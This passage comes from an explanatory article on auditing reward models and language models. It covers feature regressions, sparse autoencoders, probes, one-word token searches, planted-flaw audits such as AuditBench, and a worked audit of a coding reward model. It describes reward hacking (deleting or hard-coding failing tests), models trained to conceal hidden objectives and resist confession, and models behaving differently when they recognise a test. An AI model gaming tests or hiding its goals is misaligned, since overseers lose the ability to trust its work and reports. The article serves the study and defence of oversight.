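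The team then added corrected examples for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward models. They tested the new models on responses with added length, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, and accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same.

The search still depends on a label for each response. Both language models learn what is good or bad from the same preferences as the reward model, and the researchers used Gemini to check that the generated responses belonged in the intended class. If the people who supplied the preferences never noticed deleted tests, a language model trained on those preferences may class a response that deletes tests as good, and a high score for that response would then look correct.

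### Regressing scores on labeled features

An auditor can also describe many responses in terms of named features and estimate how much each feature affects the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model and Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 labeled each text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The team then fitted

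reward = prompt effect + Σ β_j · (1 if feature j is present, otherwise 0) + error.

The coefficient β_j estimates how many points feature j adds when the other features stay the same. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in a version of the model that hadn't been trained on Anthropic's data and 2.09 in the version that had. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training seems to have shifted the scores towards harmlessness, one of the intended qualities, and away from style.

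The trained model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the comparisons, though not all of these disagreements are necessarily errors. GPT-4's labels favoured the human choice in only 34% of the comparisons where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of those where the model agreed both times. These figures exclude comparisons in which GPT-4's labels favoured neither response. Revel and colleagues conclude that unclear or inconsistent human choices explain part of the disagreement. But the reward model and GPT-4 may also make the same mistakes, since both learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

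In another test, a language model rewrote 1% of the comparisons in a different style. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect.

A coefficient near zero for something people care about may be a sign of merging, but it can also be an average of opposite effects. For example, deleting a test might raise the score when the user asked for it and lower the score otherwise. To detect this, an auditor would have to add a term for the combination of deleting a test and being asked to. The regression also can't measure the effect of a feature that nobody labeled, and Revel and colleagues report that some labels changed when a different language model supplied them.

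### Looking for features inside the model

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find features without listing them first. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained them on two reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which produced 16,384 features for each. They ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers in safety data:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

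h⁺ is a feature's total activity on chosen answers, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety based on examples of each, and the team kept 32 features with the highest rating.

To test whether these features mattered, Shi and colleagues used them to pick the comparisons most important for safety, reversed the labels of those comparisons and retrained the reward model. Reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1% and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary chat. Reversing ten times as many labels at random had no such effect. Removing the 4% of comparisons that the features marked as least helpful to safety raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

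The experiment is good evidence that the features pick out comparisons that affect safety, but the descriptions of individual features are less reliable. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more than 3.8 times as active on chosen answers as on rejected ones (s = 0.59). It may respond to any discussion of harmful subjects, including refusals and criticism.

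The ranking can also miss distinctions that the model hasn't merged, because a feature that is equally active on chosen and rejected answers has an s of zero. If the evaluators couldn't see that laboratory figures were invented, or never compared a deletion with a repair, a feature for that distinction could exist and still be near the bottom of the list.

### Probes and labeled scores

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular property from a model's internal state. Wang, Huo and colleagues built a benchmark of probes in *Probing Preference Representations* (2026), covering six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier on the same features that its score head uses.

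The best reward model averaged 79.6% on the version with two labels per property, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With three labels per property, the best model averaged 67.0% and scored only 51.5% on correctness. No model was among the best on all six properties.

Probe accuracy seems useful for predicting how training will go. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train a policy. For every property, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But some of the accuracies may be misleading. Five different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, possibly because the classifiers always predicted the more common label.

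A successful probe shows that the features contain a distinction in a form that a linear head could use, but not that the head gives it any weight. A failed probe is also ambiguous, as Liu and colleagues' results show.

Probes can still be useful when a reward model has separate, named outputs. ArmoRM, for example, computes 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, then combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. In one informal test, the preferred response had the higher verbosity score in 39% of ordinary comparisons, which isn't evidence against the label because people may have preferred shorter responses. On pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the more verbose response got the higher score 95% of the time.

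The helpfulness score did less well. On 200 pairs of responses that differed mainly in helpfulness, it picked the more helpful response 67% of the time, while the scores labeled safety and harmlessness each did so 71% of the time. The difference is small for 200 pairs, but the result suggests that these scores don't measure separate qualities. An auditor should therefore test a labeled score on pairs that differ only in that quality, and check whether the other scores stay the same.

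### Scoring every one-word answer

If responses are short enough, an auditor can score all of them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* uses exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The researchers applied it to ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question.

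Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". On average, the ten highest-ranked answers for a Gemma reward model included five words about relationships and none about achievement. For a Llama reward model, they included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

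In the paper's controlled training experiments, the difference between Llama and Gemma was largest at the start, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Even then, Qwen still differed from the other two. Two other reward models still differed strikingly after developers had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons with a method that preserves more of the original language model.

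Few people comparing chatbot answers have to choose between freedom and love, so their comparisons do little to determine how a reward model ranks the two. The search shows which values the base model supplies in such cases, without needing a prepared list of answers. But it works fully only for one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in approximate searches over longer ones. It also has no standard for what the ranking should be, so auditors can see that two reward models differ but have to decide for themselves whether either ranking is wrong.

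### Audits with a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how often an audit finds existing flaws by planting one and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a language model that the company had trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Researchers there later released an open copy, based on Llama 3.3, that also hid its objective from automated tests.

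Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later reported that an automated agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the project's agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with behaviours that were hard to trigger, such as hard-coding test cases. Hard-coding test cases is similar to deleting a failing test.

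Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the success rate in a larger study, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

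| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Changes to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Records of test conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Many responses whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Many samples in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

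Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at finding the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents might use a tool too little, fail to separate useful results from noise, or fail to turn the results into a correct guess. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples.

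These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model that passes an audit is still flawed. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a flaw, and an auditor finds 58% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. The auditor finds 29 flawed models and misses 21, so about 30% of the 71 models that pass are flawed. The real share could be higher, because the agents in the study knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and stronger auditors would presumably do better.

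All these tests used language models, not reward models, and the planted flaws were behaviours that somebody could describe in a sentence. The same design could work for merged distinctions. Researchers could remove one item, such as the list of changed files, from a reward model's input and see whether auditors who can examine complete cases work out what is missing.

### An audit of a coding reward model

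An auditor can combine these methods to audit the reward model in the earlier coding example, whose only feature is whether the tests pass. The first step is to list the differences that matter among cases where the tests pass. The agent may have repaired the program, deleted the failing test, weakened it, or written code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. It also matters whether the user asked for the change, since deleting an outdated test on request is correct.

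The auditor then builds pairs of cases that differ in only one of these ways. Both cases in a pair should have the same task, the same closing message and explanations of the same length. Each pair that compares a repair with a deletion should also have a version in which the user asked for the deletion. The auditor should also build control pairs that differ only in things that don't matter, such as variable names.

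Comparing the scores is simple for this reward model because it gives every passing case the same score. If the developer adds the list of changed files and uses a large language model to read it, the scores will probably differ a little. The control pairs show whether that difference is meaningful. Suppose a repair scores 0.05 points more on average than deleting a test, but renaming variables typically changes the score by 0.3. Renaming variables then affects the score more than the choice between repair and deletion does, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 51% of people prefer the repair.

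If the scores are too close, the auditor can train a probe on the internal state to detect deletions, then test it on tasks it wasn't trained on. A probe can fail because it isn't flexible enough, so it is worth trying a nonlinear probe and one that reads sparse autoencoder features.

| Result for a repair and a deletion | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are identical | The input leaves out what the agent did | Add the list of changed files |
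| The scores are close, but a linear probe detects deletions | The score head gives the difference too little weight | Add comparisons that depend on it and refit the head |
| The scores are close, and only a more flexible probe detects deletions | The features hold the difference in a form the head can't use | Train the features further or use a more flexible head |
| The scores are close, and every probe fails | The features probably merge the two cases | Change the features |
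| The repair scores clearly higher, even when the user asked for the deletion | The model penalises all deletions | Add comparisons in which the request varies |
| The better action scores clearly higher under both requests | The model makes the distinction on these pairs | Test a trained policy |

In the last test, the auditor trains a policy briefly on the reward and has people read every file change in a random sample of its passing runs. This test is necessary because scores on prepared cases aren't enough to establish what a policy will do after training. If 60 sampled runs contain no unrequested deletion, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passing runs contain one. Reading the highest-scoring runs is also useful, because those are where the policy is most likely to have found an error in the reward.

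The test tasks should resemble real work, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In a study of audits for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), Anthropic gave the auditing agent real codebases and other material from actual use. The average win rate on its measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

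Auditors can test only for distinctions they can name. The pairs and probes in this audit cover deleted tests because somebody thought to check for them. Someone reading complete runs may notice a difference nobody had thought of, such as an agent changing the program's settings so that the failing test never runs. The auditor can then name that difference and build pairs for it. But a reader can't notice a difference that the record doesn't contain, so for Ruth's laboratory reports, the auditor would have to find out whether anyone had run the tests.
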